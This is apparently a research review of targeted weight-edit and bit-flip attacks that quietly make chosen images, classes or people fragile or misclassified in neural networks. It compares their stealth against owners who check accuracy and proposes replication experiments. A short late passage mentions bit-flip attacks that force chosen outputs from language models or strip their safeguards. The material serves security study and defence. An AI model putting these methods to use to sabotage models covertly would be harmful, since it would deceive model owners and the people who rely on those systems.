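Yu and colleagues chose label 0, aeroplanes, for the direct attack. Before the attack, VGG19 had an accuracy of 80% and an adversarial accuracy of 45% over all ten labels, and ResNet56 had 83% and 49%.

| Network | δ | Accuracy, other labels | Adversarial accuracy, other labels | Accuracy, aeroplanes | Printed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.02 | 77% | 35% | 11% | 0.65 |
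| VGG19 | 0.04 | 78% | 40% | 3% | 0.83 |
| VGG19 | 0.06 | 79% | 42% | 1% | 0.92 |
| VGG19 | 0.08 | 80% | 43% | 1% | 0.95 |
| VGG19 | 0.10 | 80% | 45% | 1% | 0.99 |
| ResNet56 | 0.02 | 82% | 46% | 52% | 0.38 |
| ResNet56 | 0.04 | 81% | 47% | 35% | 0.57 |
| ResNet56 | 0.06 | 81% | 47% | 10% | 0.83 |
| ResNet56 | 0.08 | 81% | 46% | 4% | 0.90 |
| ResNet56 | 0.10 | 80% | 46% | 1% | 0.93 |

On VGG19, a larger budget mainly helped protect the other labels. At a budget of 2%, aeroplane accuracy had already collapsed, but adversarial accuracy on the other labels was only 35%, lower than after random changes of the same size. It recovered to 45% at a budget of 10%. On ResNet56, the other labels lost little at any budget, and a larger budget mainly increased the damage to aeroplanes. This is the preprint's best evidence that an attacker can protect robustness on some images while damaging the network's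 behaviour on others.

The rounded entries for ResNet56 give rates of 0.35, 0.54, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.89, and all five printed rates are higher. Rounding could explain the differences at 6% and 8%, but not at 2%, 4% and 10%. The differences are at most 0.04 and don't affect the conclusion that the attack works.

Just lowering the network's score for aeroplanes, which leaves the other labels unharmed, might have worked as well. Yu and colleagues did not compare their training algorithm with this edit, so their results don't show how much the algorithm adds. It is also unclear how far an attacker could lower the score with weight changes of only 2%.

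The direct rate also does not measure the attack's effect on overall accuracy. With ten equally common labels, the VGG19 attack at 10% lowers overall accuracy to about 72%, just over 90% of its original value. The ResNet56 attacks at 6% and above would fail the 90% rule.

Results for one label are also weak evidence about labels in general. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) measured an adversarial accuracy of 74.5% on cars and 34.4% on cats for a single CIFAR-10 network, so results for aeroplanes can't replace tests on cars or cats.

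### What the preprint does not report

The largest gap is that Yu and colleagues report neither accuracy nor adversarial accuracy for any image other than the one each single-image edit targeted. Each edit produced a complete network, which they could have run on the rest of the test set. The loss had no term for the other images, so the damage could range from one fragile image to a network with no robustness left.

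The attacks on all inputs weakly suggest that single-image edits are selective at 2%. At that level, an edit designed to make every image fragile still left VGG19 with 38% adversarial accuracy. It would be a little surprising if an edit fitted to one image did much more harm by accident, although that edit was also free to reduce accuracy on other images. At 10%, the attack on all inputs left only 8% adversarial accuracy, so it gives no such hint. If single-image edits are selective at all, the 2% results are more likely to show it.

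The preprint defines the single-label attack and gives a loss for it, but it also reports no results for that attack. The aeroplane results don't show whether the attack works, because a single-label attack has to keep unmodified aeroplanes correctly classified.

The preprint doesn't give the step size or the number of steps in either phase, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to guess them. It reports averages without any measure of spread, and it tests the targeted attacks only with budgeted weight changes, not with swapped weights.

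The 2023 conference paper may go further than the 2022 preprint. In its abstract, Yu and colleagues describe a broader test, with networks trained using various robust training methods and evaluated with various adversarial attacks. The abstract doesn't mention attacks on one input or one label, so the figures above should count only as results of the preprint.

### Has anyone repeated it?

As of December 2026, no one seems to have replicated the single-image test or the aeroplane test, or to have tested the single-label attack. Some later studies look similar but address other questions.

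Duan and colleagues tested their 2026 defence against what they call the Adversarial Parameter Attack, but they cite a 2019 paper on flipping bits in memory as its source. Their version raises the loss until the network misclassifies unmodified images. A variant that changed weights by up to 8/255 made unprotected CIFAR-10 networks misclassify images they had previously classified correctly: 20% of them for ResNet32 and 23% for VGG16. They didn't measure adversarial accuracy, so these figures don't measure fragility.

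*Enhancing Adversarial Attacks via Parameter Adaptive Adversarial Attack* (Jin and colleagues, 2024) also adjusts weights for a particular image, but the purpose is to find better changes to the image, not to produce a sabotaged network.

The closest evidence on making one label fragile comes from data poisoning, where the attacker alters the training images but the victim trains the network. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack on networks that classify many noisy copies of an image and take a vote. Their robustness can be measured by a certified radius, a distance within which the vote provably stays the same. The attack used ten sets of poisoned images for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10, each aimed at one class, and it lowered the target class's average certified radius every time. Poisoned images that targeted the ship class and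 were made with a small network, ResNet-20, also worked on larger networks.

So an attacker can deliberately lower one class's robustness, at least with this method. But the reported radii come from 500 test images of the target class, so they can't show whether the other classes stayed as robust. Retraining also doesn't limit how far the weights move, so the result doesn't show what a 2% edit could do.

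### The missing experiment

The obvious next step is to repeat the single-image attack and look at everything else. A workable version, with sizes that are only suggestions, would go like this:

1. Take an adversarially trained VGG19 and ResNet56, to match the preprint, and a more recent robust network.
2. Pick 100 target images at random, ten per label, from those that survive a long PGD search with many restarts.
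3. Set aside 500 other images for the attacker to use in the loss, and 2,000 more that the attacker never sees.
4. Compute the edits at budgets from 0.1% to 10%, since 2% was already enough to break every target.
5. Run PGD afresh against each edited network, on the target and on every unseen image that was robust before the edit.

Step 5 needs a new search for adversarial examples because the edit can create ones that did not exist before. It should also track each image separately, because if 50 images lose their robustness and 50 others gain it, adversarial accuracy stays the same even though the attacker has failed to keep 50 images robust. About 900 of the 2,000 unseen images would start out robust on VGG19. If none of them became fragile, the true rate of collateral damage for that edit would probably be below about 0.3%.

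The next step should be to sort the unseen images by how close they are to the target. The angle between an image's activations and the target's in a late layer of the original network is a better measure than pixel distance, because it determines how difficult protection is. For each target, one could compare the 100 nearest robust images with the 100 farthest, and separately compare images that share the target's label with images that don't.

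Another useful test would use altered copies of the target that lie more than 2ε from it, such as its mirror image or a version shifted by one pixel. If those copies also became fragile, the attack would affect many versions of a picture, not just one file.

Four kinds of edit belong in the comparison:

- the preprint's attack, fitted to the target alone
- the same attack with added terms for accuracy and adversarial accuracy on the attacker's 500 images
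- the same attack with only the accuracy term added
- random changes within the same budget.

The version with only the accuracy term matters because it represents an attacker who checks only ordinary test results. Evans and Tanner's formula could supply another edit of this kind, which would change the network's answer on an altered copy within ε of the target while keeping its outputs on the target and the protected images fixed.

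If the preprint's attack made distant images lose their robustness as often as near ones, the 2022 result would be an attack on the whole distribution, measured at one point. If it damaged only near neighbours, the attack would be selective but imprecise, and the added terms might fix that. My guess is that the 2% edits would be fairly selective and the 10% edits would not, but I base that on little more than the VGG19 figures above.

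Tests of the single-label attack should likewise target each of the ten labels in turn and report accuracy and adversarial accuracy separately for every label.

These experiments require little computation. For one network and one kind of edit, five budgets and 100 targets make 500 edited networks. Running a twenty-step PGD search on 900 images for each network takes nine million gradient computations, probably a few hours at most on a single modern graphics processor. Restarts would multiply that, but an experimenter could use them only on images for which the first search finds no adversarial example.

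## What is gained and lost compared with attacking every input?

In the 2022 experiments, single pictures lost their robustness at a much smaller weight budget than pictures in general did. But an edit for one picture gives the attacker only one new usable input. The difference in budget might also disappear if the attacker had to keep every other picture robust.

### Results for attacks on all inputs

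Yu and colleagues computed each edit for the whole-distribution attack from 500 images that the network already classified correctly. They then tested the edited networks on a broader set of CIFAR-10 images, on which the original networks were 80% and 83% accurate. Each cell below gives accuracy, then adversarial accuracy, in per cent.

| Weight budget δ | VGG19, random change | VGG19, attack | ResNet56, random change | ResNet56, attack |
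|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 / 45 | 80 / 45 | 83.1 / 48.5 | 83 / 49 |
| 0.02 | 80 / 39 | 78 / 38 | 82.9 / 48.0 | 84 / 39 |
| 0.04 | 80 / 37 | 77 / 30 | 82.7 / 48.0 | 85 / 27 |
| 0.06 | 79 / 36 | 76 / 22 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 86 / 14 |
| 0.08 | 78 / 35 | 76 / 10 | 81.7 / 46.6 | 87 / 6 |
| 0.10 | 78 / 34 | 77 / 8 | 81.0 / 45.5 | 87 / 1 |

At a budget of 10%, the attack had an adversarial rate of 0.79 on VGG19, compared with 0.24 for random changes. On ResNet56, the rates were 0.98 and 0.06. All ten attacks met the 90% rule for accuracy. For VGG19, the minimum under that rule is 72%, and the lowest accuracy was 76%.

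ResNet56 even became more accurate. The network already classified the 500 images correctly, so the extra correct answers must have come from other images. Perhaps adversarial training had reduced the network's accuracy, as it did in the tests by Mądry and colleagues, and the attack partly reversed that training. An owner who checked only accuracy would think the network had improved.

On VGG19 at a 2% budget, the attack did little better than random changes, leaving adversarial accuracy one percentage point lower and accuracy two points lower than they did. Yu and colleagues concluded that the network is approximately safe at budgets up to 2%. That can only be true of attacks on all inputs, because the same budget was enough to make each of their 100 chosen pictures fragile.

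The sparse variant, which swaps pairs of weights, scored 0.36, 0.44 and 0.47 on VGG19 when it changed 8, 12 and 16 matrices. On ResNet56, it scored 0.45, 0.59 and 0.71 with 10, 20 and 30 matrices, though the 30-matrix attack broke the 90% rule. Without that rule, random swaps in eight VGG19 matrices would rank above the carefully chosen ones, with a score of 0.41 against 0.36. The random swaps fail the rule, while the chosen swaps just pass because they left accuracy at exactly 72%.

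### Deeper and wider networks

Yu and colleagues also attacked versions of VGG19 with extra layers or wider layers. These are the adversarial rates, based on adversarial accuracy:

| Network | Rate at δ = 0.02 | Rate at δ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 8 more layers | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 16 more layers | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 24 more layers | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 32 more layers | 0.34 | 0.53 |
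| 1.25 times as wide | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 2 times as wide | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 times as wide | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The attack worked better on the deepest networks, which Yu and colleagues take as support for their theorems about depth. But they didn't try random changes on the deeper networks, which may simply have been more sensitive to any weight change. VGG19 with 24 extra layers fell from 79% to 73% accuracy at a budget of 2%, while the original VGG19 lost only two points. Depth alone doesn't cause this sensitivity, since random changes barely affected ResNet56, which has about three times as many layers as VGG19.

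Width made no consistent difference. The widest network looks easier to attack at 2%, but its rate based on the approximate radius was 0.12, similar to the rates for the narrower networks. The theorems for a single wide layer don't necessarily imply that wider real networks are easier to attack, because they hold fixed several constants that may change with width. Yu and colleagues suggest that much of the extra width is redundant and gives the attack few new directions to search.

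They ran these tests only for attacks on all inputs. Whether depth also makes a single picture easier to break is unknown.

### One picture and all pictures at the same budget

Yu and colleagues calculated rates from the approximate radius for both kinds of attack, which allows a comparison budget by budget:

| Weight budget δ | VGG19, one picture | VGG19, all inputs | ResNet56, one picture | ResNet56, all inputs |
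|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

On VGG19, the chosen pictures and the full set started with almost the same average radius, 0.078 and 0.077. A budget of 2% cut the radius to 0.016 for the chosen pictures, while the attack on all inputs needed between 8% and 10% to reach the same radius. The rate for all inputs also includes a factor for retained accuracy, but this factor was never below 0.95 on VGG19, so it explains little of the gap.

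The way the edits were tested may explain more of the difference. Yu and colleagues tested each single-picture edit on the picture used to compute it, but they tested the edits for all inputs on a set that must have included many images outside the 500 used to compute them. An edit usually works best on the images used to compute it, so a fairer comparison would use the results on those 500 images, but the preprint doesn't report those results.

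ResNet56 is a weaker comparison because its chosen pictures started with an average radius of 0.057, about three times the 0.0194 for all images. They ended at 0.008. A picture that went from 0.0194 to 0.008 would score only 0.59, well above the 0.22 for all inputs at 2% but below the 0.77 at 10%. The 10% attack on all inputs left a smaller average radius (0.0044) than any attack on single pictures.

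Counting how many robust images became fragile under PGD partly avoids this problem. At a 2% budget, the single-picture edits broke all 100 targets on both networks, while the edits for all inputs reduced adversarial accuracy by about a sixth on VGG19 and a fifth on ResNet56. At 10%, the edits for all inputs reduced it by 82% on VGG19 and 98% on ResNet56. On ResNet56, then, choosing a single target helps a lot at 2% but hardly at all at 10%.

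### Why one picture is easier to break

A weight change that targets one picture only has to shrink that picture's robustness radius and keep its answer correct. A weight change that targets every input has to work on thousands of pictures at once, and the best change for one picture may have little effect on another.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, studied a training method that repeatedly looks for the small weight change that raises the loss most. They compared one change shared by a whole batch of examples with a separate change for each example. At the same budget, the best separate changes always raise the average loss at least as much as the best shared one:

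max over edits of (average rise in loss) ≤ average of (max over edits of each example's rise in loss)

Suppose edit A raises the loss by 5 on one picture and by 1 on another, and edit B raises it by 1 on the first and 4 on the second. The best shared edit is A, with an average rise of 3. If each picture can have its own edit, the average rise is 4.5.

How much an attacker loses by sharing depends on how similar the pictures' gradients are. Suppose N pictures have gradients of equal length with respect to the weights, and the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is c. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the edit, the best small shared edit achieves this fraction of the average rise from separate edits:

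√( (1 + (N − 1)c) / N )

For 500 pictures, the fraction is 0.04 if the gradients are all at right angles to one another (c = 0), 0.32 if c = 0.1 and 0.71 if c = 0.5. Nobody has reported c for the networks in the 2022 experiments.

Zhou and colleagues used the ordinary loss, but the inequality also holds for the adversarial loss because it doesn't depend on what the loss measures. It is guaranteed only if the attacker finds the best possible edit each time, which gradient steps may not do. The inequality makes the large gap at 2% unsurprising, but it doesn't predict the size of that gap or how much the robustness radius shrinks.

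The inequality also assumes a separate copy of the network for each example. For Zhou and colleagues, this means more computation, but it is a bigger problem for an attacker, because the victim runs only one network. In the 2022 test, each of the 100 fragile pictures had its own edited network. Making all 100 fragile in the same network would require a shared edit, which would lose some of the advantage.

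### What it costs to spare the rest

An attacker who wants to make one picture fragile and leave the other 9,999 in a test set unharmed can choose from far fewer edits than one who attacks every input, though the target is still easy to break. With VGG19's original figures, both attacks would have to preserve about 8,000 correct answers, but the single-picture attack would also have to preserve the robustness of about 4,500 images, which the whole-distribution attack is designed to destroy.

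These extra conditions can make the selective attack harder than attacking every input. In a linear classifier, for example, an edit that preserves the margins of two pictures can make both fragile but, as shown earlier, can't make only the one with the larger radius fragile. Deep networks are more flexible, so this example proves only that the selective attack can be harder.

The aeroplane experiment gives some evidence that protection uses up budget, since VGG19's other labels kept their full adversarial accuracy only at 10%.

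Research on forcing wrong answers also suggests that an attacker can reduce side effects but not ignore them. In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for small weight changes that make a network misclassify chosen images while keeping its labels for others. Their method reduced accuracy by 0.8% on MNIST and 1.0% on CIFAR, compared with 3.86% and 2.35% for the earlier method by Liu and colleagues. It could force wrong answers on only about ten images at a time in the networks they used. They didn't measure robustness, so the limit on how many images can be made fragile at once could be quite different.

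Batch normalisation, which the budgeted attacks also alter, may be another source of side effects in the single-picture attacks. These layers use averages that normally come from many images. If the attack recomputed them from the one target picture, it could disturb the network's output on all other images. The preprint doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

### A label as the middle case

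If the attacker doesn't need to protect anything, one label should be harder to break than one picture and easier than all inputs together. By the inequality above, a separate edit for each label can raise the average adversarial loss at least as much as one edit for all labels, and a separate edit for each picture can raise it at least as much as a separate edit for each label.

It may also be fairly easy to change the network's answers on many pictures with the same label at once. The smallest edit given by Evans and Tanner's formula has approximately low rank if the layer's activations do, so changing the answers on a thousand cat pictures doesn't have to take a thousand independent directions. But this result is about changing answers, and keeping the network robust on the other nine labels may still be difficult.

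Training can shift robustness from some labels to others. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes a training method that made a ResNet-18 more robust on cats and deer, its most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes, but slightly less robust on some of the stronger ones. Full training can move the weights much further than an edit of a few percent, though, so a small edit may not have the same effect.

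Yu and colleagues judged attacking one label much easier than attacking all inputs, and found similar rates for a label and a single picture. However, their figures for a label come from the direct attack, so the rate of 0.65 on VGG19 at 2%, compared with 0.15 for all inputs, reflects aeroplanes that the network misclassified outright.

### Which attack is more useful?

The table uses VGG19's original figures and assumes 10,000 test images in ten equal classes. In the last two rows, the figures for one input and one label assume that the attack makes the whole target fragile and harms nothing else, and that the label has average robustness.

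| | One input | One label | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before the edit | the exact picture, plus other images if they need protection | images of the target label and of the others | 500 labelled images in the 2022 tests |
| Weight budget | 2% broke 100 of 100 targets (measured) | not measured | 10% removed 82% of adversarial accuracy (measured) |
| Robustness of other inputs | not measured | not measured | nothing to protect |
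| Extra images that are correct but fragile | 1 (inferred) | about 450 (inferred) | about 3,400 at 10% (from measured rates) |
| Average adversarial accuracy afterwards | 44.99% (inferred) | 40.5% (inferred) | 8% at 10% (measured) |

An attacker who would accept any picture may not need to edit the weights. Before the attack, VGG19 classified 35% of images correctly but not robustly, and ResNet56 did so for 34%. At a budget of 10%, the whole-distribution attack raised these shares to 69% and 86%. The main gain is reliability, because the chance that PGD can fool the network on a new picture it classifies correctly rises from 44% to 90% on VGG19 and from 41% to 99% on ResNet56. The attacker can also choose the picture after editing the weights.

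A single-picture edit is worthwhile when the attacker needs the network to fail on one particular picture and the unedited network is robust on it. If the attacker knows only that the picture will show a cat, a single-label attack is more suitable.

Attacks on one input or one label are also harder to notice from average adversarial accuracy. Making every image of a typical label fragile would lower VGG19's average from 45% to 40.5%, while random weight changes of up to 2% caused a larger drop. An owner who saw only the average might attribute the drop to harmless rounding of the weights.

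The drop is even smaller if the label already had low robustness. Shah and colleagues showed that their average robustness score is exactly the weighted average of the class scores. In one CIFAR-10 model, cats scored 0.038 and cars 0.232, with an average of 0.126 across all classes. Removing all robustness from cats would lower that average by 3%, and doing the same to cars would lower it by 18%. But the attacker gains less from attacking cats, because more of them are likely to be fragile already.

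Looking at each class separately helps only if the attack changes the measure being used. The score used by Shah and colleagues depends only on the network's outputs for unaltered images. The edits in Yu and colleagues' existence proofs leave those outputs unchanged, so every class would keep its score however much robustness it lost. A PGD test of each class could reveal the loss because it runs the network on altered images.

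## How does this differ from forcing a wrong answer directly?

Most research on targeted weight edits has a simpler goal than fragility, which is to make the network misclassify the chosen input without any change to its pixels. This research began before the 2022 preprint by Yu and colleagues, and some of its experiments are larger. But it measures the damage to other inputs by how accurately the network classifies them.

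### Hiding one wrong answer

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, proposed two ways to force a wrong answer. The single bias attack changes one number. In the version described by Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, that number is the constant the last layer adds to the wrong class's score. Raising it affects every input, so many other inputs end up in the wrong class too. The gradient descent attack adjusts many weights in small steps, then undoes the smallest changes for as long as the attack still works. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, quote an accuracy of 60% after the first attack and 82% after the second.

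The fault sneaking attack of 2019 added an explicit requirement for other images. Zhao and colleagues give their algorithm R labelled images. The first S must receive wrong labels chosen by the attacker, and the rest must keep their correct ones. The algorithm minimises the size of the weight change plus a penalty for each image on which some other class outscores the assigned label. With a single wrong answer (S = 1), the accuracy on the full test sets depended heavily on R:

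| Images supplied (R) | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 85.2% | 57.7% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 67.5% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 72.3% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 78.5% |

Protecting 49 images was far from enough to protect the rest. An attacker who also wants to preserve robustness would probably need a large sample too.

Zhao and colleagues also found that they could change the fewest parameters by modifying the last layer. When they didn't have to preserve the network's answers on other images, forcing one wrong answer on MNIST required changing 222 parameters in that layer, compared with 14,016 in an earlier one. Most later attacks also concentrate on the last layer.

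### Flipping about seven bits

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, limited how many bits they changed in memory. Their main tests used 8-bit networks, which store each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiply it by a fixed step size. Flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by one step, while flipping the highest changes it by 128 steps, turning a stored 5 into −123. Yu and colleagues instead let every weight change, but only by a few per cent.

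Suppose the attacker wants the network to label a certain picture of a hen as "goose". Hen is the source class and goose is the target class. The attack changes only the last-layer weights that feed the scores for these two classes, so all other class scores stay the same on every input. In ResNet18, the last layer receives 512 activations, so with 8-bit weights the attacker chooses among 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 bits.

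The loss has one term for the chosen picture and one for everything else. Let m be the highest score that any class other than hen had before the attack, and let g be a gap set by the attacker. The first term is

max( m + g − F_goose, 0 ) + max( F_hen − m + g, 0 )

It reaches zero only when the goose score is at least g above m and the hen score at least g below it. If the hen picture originally scores 9 for hen and at most 6 for anything else, a gap of 3 requires a goose score of at least 9 and a hen score of at most 3. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on a set of other images (128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). The attack minimises

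first term + λ · second term, with at most k flipped bits

where λ sets how much the other images count.

Bits can only be 0 or 1, so gradient steps don't apply directly. Bai and colleagues get around this by temporarily letting each bit take any value, while pulling the list of bits towards both a cube whose corners are the valid lists and the sphere that passes through those corners. The two shapes meet only at the corners, as a square and the circle around it do. The pull grows stronger during the run until every value is nearly 0 or 1.

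They start with a large λ and a small k. If the attack fails, they halve λ, up to eight times, and then double k and start again. This loosening helps to explain why all the attacks succeeded. Each row below averages 1,000 attacks, each on one image:

| 8-bit network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 69.50% | 69.41% | 7.37 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 73.31% | 73.28% | 69.89 |
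| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 88.20% | 5.57 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.20% | 86.06% | 7.40 |

In their introduction, Bai and colleagues quote the ResNet18 result, an accuracy loss of 0.09 percentage points. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class out of 50,000, so misclassifying every hen would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 points. A loss of 0.09 points could therefore mean that forcing one hen picture into "goose" also caused the network to misclassify most other hens. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images, the loss was 4 to 7 points, or several hundred test images for one intended error.

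The earlier methods, adapted to the same 8-bit ResNet18, preserved accuracy about as well but needed more flips. The gradient descent attack of Liu and colleagues flipped 18.5 bits on average and left 69.26% accuracy, while fault sneaking flipped 441 and left 69.27%. When Bai and colleagues retrained the last layer on their own loss with no limit on flips, the attack changed about 277,000 bits and accuracy fell to 59.33%. Limiting the flips therefore seems both to keep accuracy on other images higher and to make the attack easier to carry out.

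### A whole class

T-BFA, short for targeted bit-flip attack, forces wrong answers on all images of one class. In each round of a greedy search, it finds the bit with the largest gradient in each layer, flips it, records the loss and undoes the flip. It then keeps only the flip that gave the lowest loss.

Rakin and colleagues tested three versions of a bit-flip attack on an 8-bit ResNet18 with 69.23% accuracy on ImageNet. The first tries to send all images to one class, and 33 bit flips made the network classify almost every image as a goose. The second targets only hens, which it sends to the goose class, and ignores the effect on other classes. It took 17 flips and reduced accuracy to 32%. The third, the stealthy one-to-one attack, adds a loss term that keeps images of other classes correct. It took 27 flips on average, made the network classify every hen in the test as a goose, and reduced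 accuracy to 59.5%.

The added term saved a lot of accuracy, but the network still lost almost ten points. Hens account for at most 0.1 of those points, so nearly all the loss was in classes the attacker meant to spare. One likely reason is that the attack used only 25 images from other classes, in a data set with 1,000 classes. Rakin and colleagues point to network size instead, since the much smaller MobileNetV2 fell from 72% to 34%. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because even with 500 images of other classes on CIFAR-10, ResNet20's accuracy on those classes ended between 31% and 88%, depending on the pair of classes.

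The stealthy version resembles Yu and colleagues' direct attack on aeroplanes. The main difference is that they also designed their loss to keep the other labels robust, and measured whether those labels stayed robust.

### A chosen person

Face recognition networks have no fixed list of classes. FaceNet, which Zehavi and colleagues attacked, turns each photograph into 512 numbers that are treated as a direction in space. If the angle between two photographs' directions is below a threshold, the system classifies them as the same person. The directions for one person's photographs cluster around an average direction.

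To hide a person, the attacker computes that average from some photographs and multiplies the last weight matrix by a projection that removes the component along it. Only each photograph's deviation from the average remains, and these deviations point in nearly unrelated directions. For example, two photographs that each lie 40° from the average, with deviations at right angles to each other, start 54° apart and end 90° apart, so the system no longer matches them. Other people's vectors hardly change, because a single direction accounts for, on average, only 1/512 of an unrelated vector's squared length.

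The attacker makes two people look the same by removing the difference between their average directions, which puts both clusters in the same place. Stretching along the shared direction then narrows the merged cluster.

Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities, one at a time. The edited networks failed to match two photographs of the hidden person 97.0% to 98.3% of the time. Accuracy on other people, originally 99.35%, fell by at most 0.10 percentage points. Hiding all ten in one network lowered that accuracy to 98.87%. Merging Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson worked on 98.5% of pairs of photographs. For merges of randomly chosen people, the success rate ranged from 94.8% with the better network on a standard test to 67.5% with the weaker network on a harder test.

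Unlike the bit-flip attacks, this edit uses no training and no images of anyone else. It relies only on the geometry of the features to preserve recognition of other people. The basic version leaves a trace because removing a direction lowers the weight matrix's rank by one. Zehavi and colleagues describe a variant that restores the rank using input directions the original matrix ignored.

### Accuracy is not robustness

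These results don't show whether other inputs stayed robust, because none of them include adversarial accuracy or a robustness radius. Bai and colleagues report accuracy after the attack, the success rate and the number of flipped bits. Rakin and colleagues use much the same measures, as do Zhao and colleagues, who count changed parameters instead of bits. Zehavi and colleagues report the success rate and accuracy on other people. The later comparisons give the same kinds of figures for the 2017 attacks.

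A network can stay accurate and still lose its robustness. The clearest evidence is the whole-distribution attack by Yu and colleagues, which made ResNet56 more accurate while removing almost all of its robustness.

A few bit flips could have a similar effect on individual images. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero on a picture of a duck, and a flip raises the weight from that unit to "goose" by 4. The picture's scores don't change, so testing accuracy on it doesn't reveal the flip. But if some pixel change within ε raises the unit's output to 0.5, the goose score on the altered picture is 2 higher than it would have been without the flip. If "duck" led "goose" by 1.5 on the altered picture before the flip, the network now gets that picture wrong. The preservation terms in these attacks are computed only on unaltered images, so they don't prevent this.

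The edits might still have fairly little effect on other inputs. Bai and colleagues drew the decision boundaries of a small network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. Their attack moved the boundary mainly near the attacked point, while the gradient descent attack of Liu and colleagues moved it drastically, especially for one class. This is encouraging for selective attacks, but it may not carry over to photographs, where a boundary can come closer in thousands of directions instead of two.

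The face recognition edit seems more likely to preserve robustness. After the projection, feature changes along the removed direction no longer have any effect, while changes in other directions matter almost as much as before. The network therefore probably keeps most of whatever robustness it had for people whose features lie far from the hidden person's. This is inferred from the geometry, and nobody seems to have tested it with PGD.

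For the image classifiers, running PGD on the attacked networks would not settle whether the published attacks also reduce robustness on other images, because Bai and colleagues mostly attacked networks trained in the ordinary way, which have little robustness to lose at ε = 8/255. A useful test would repeat the bit-flip attack on an adversarially trained network and measure its robustness on the other images before and after.

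### A visible error or a hidden weakness

Anyone who runs the chosen input and knows its correct label will notice a forced error, but a fragile input passes this test because the network still classifies it correctly. This helps the attacker little if the owner doesn't have the input, since the owner can't test it and would miss a single forced error too. The advantage is much larger when the target is a whole class, because a per-class accuracy table would expose a forced error immediately.

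If the weight change forced a wrong answer directly, an investigator can reproduce the error by running the original file again. With a fragile input, the network still classifies the original file correctly, so the investigator needs the altered version that the attacker submitted.

Making a network fragile requires a second step, in which someone submits the altered picture. Forcing an error directly requires no control over the input, and the edits by Zehavi and colleagues work on ordinary photographs of the chosen person. Even the single-image attack by Bai and colleagues probably tolerates slight differences, such as those from file compression, because it optimizes for a wide gap between the right and wrong scores.

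Making a picture fragile can take a smaller weight change than forcing a wrong answer on it. As we gradually strengthen an edit that forces a wrong answer on a robust picture, the picture's margin falls continuously from positive to negative. Just before the margin reaches zero, the network still classifies the picture correctly, but some neighbouring picture already has a negative margin, so the original picture is fragile. This holds for any such edit, unless the picture sits exactly where the margin is lowest.

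When an edit changes only the last layer, the scores change in proportion to the edit's strength. If the full edit lowers a margin of 1.2 over the strongest wrong class by 2.0, the answer changes at 60% strength. At 59%, the margin is 0.02 and the answer is still correct. Stopping at 59% leaves the network almost undecided about the original picture, which an owner who monitors confidence might notice. The cancelling edits in the existence proofs avoid this because they leave the margin at the original picture unchanged. Scaling also requires weights that can take intermediate values, so in an 8-bit network the attacker would have to look for a smaller set of bit flips instead.

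*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the 2021 method with an attack that falls between these two goals. The attacker flips bits and also designs a trigger, a small square patch meant to send any picture carrying it to the target class. On the 8-bit ResNet18, the attack needed 3.4 flips on average, worked on 95.6% of images with the patch and lowered accuracy on images without it by 0.05 points. As with a fragile input, someone must alter the picture, but the patch is plainly visible and the same one can be used on any picture.

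Larger patches needed fewer changes to the weights. These are averages for an 8-bit ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, where pictures are 32 × 32 pixels and original accuracy was 92.16%:

| Patch size | Bits flipped | Accuracy without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 14.9 | 51.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 × 10 | 4.3 | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.1 | 92.2% | 99.99% |

The more of the input the attacker controls, the smaller the weight edit can be, and the less it harms the model's results on other images. With a patch that covers a quarter of the picture, the attacker hardly needs to change the weights. Pang and colleagues found the same kind of tradeoff when they combined changes to one picture with changes to the model. Making a picture fragile also relies on this tradeoff, but with a much stricter limit on how far the picture may change.

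### Work since 2025

Recent papers have kept the older goal. *ObfusBFA* (2025), which proposes a defence against bit flips, defines a targeted attack as one that manipulates predictions for specific inputs while other inputs keep their correct ones. It cites the attack by Bai and colleagues as an example. *TFL* (2026) applies the idea to language models, aiming to produce an output of the attacker's choice for selected prompts while preserving correct behaviour on unrelated ones. Earlier bit-flip attacks on such models mostly degraded them in general or removed their safeguards, without controlling particular outputs. Both *ObfusBFA* and *TFL* state only that answers for the other inputs should stay correct, not that they should be robust.

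## Could an attacker make the change, and could the owner notice?

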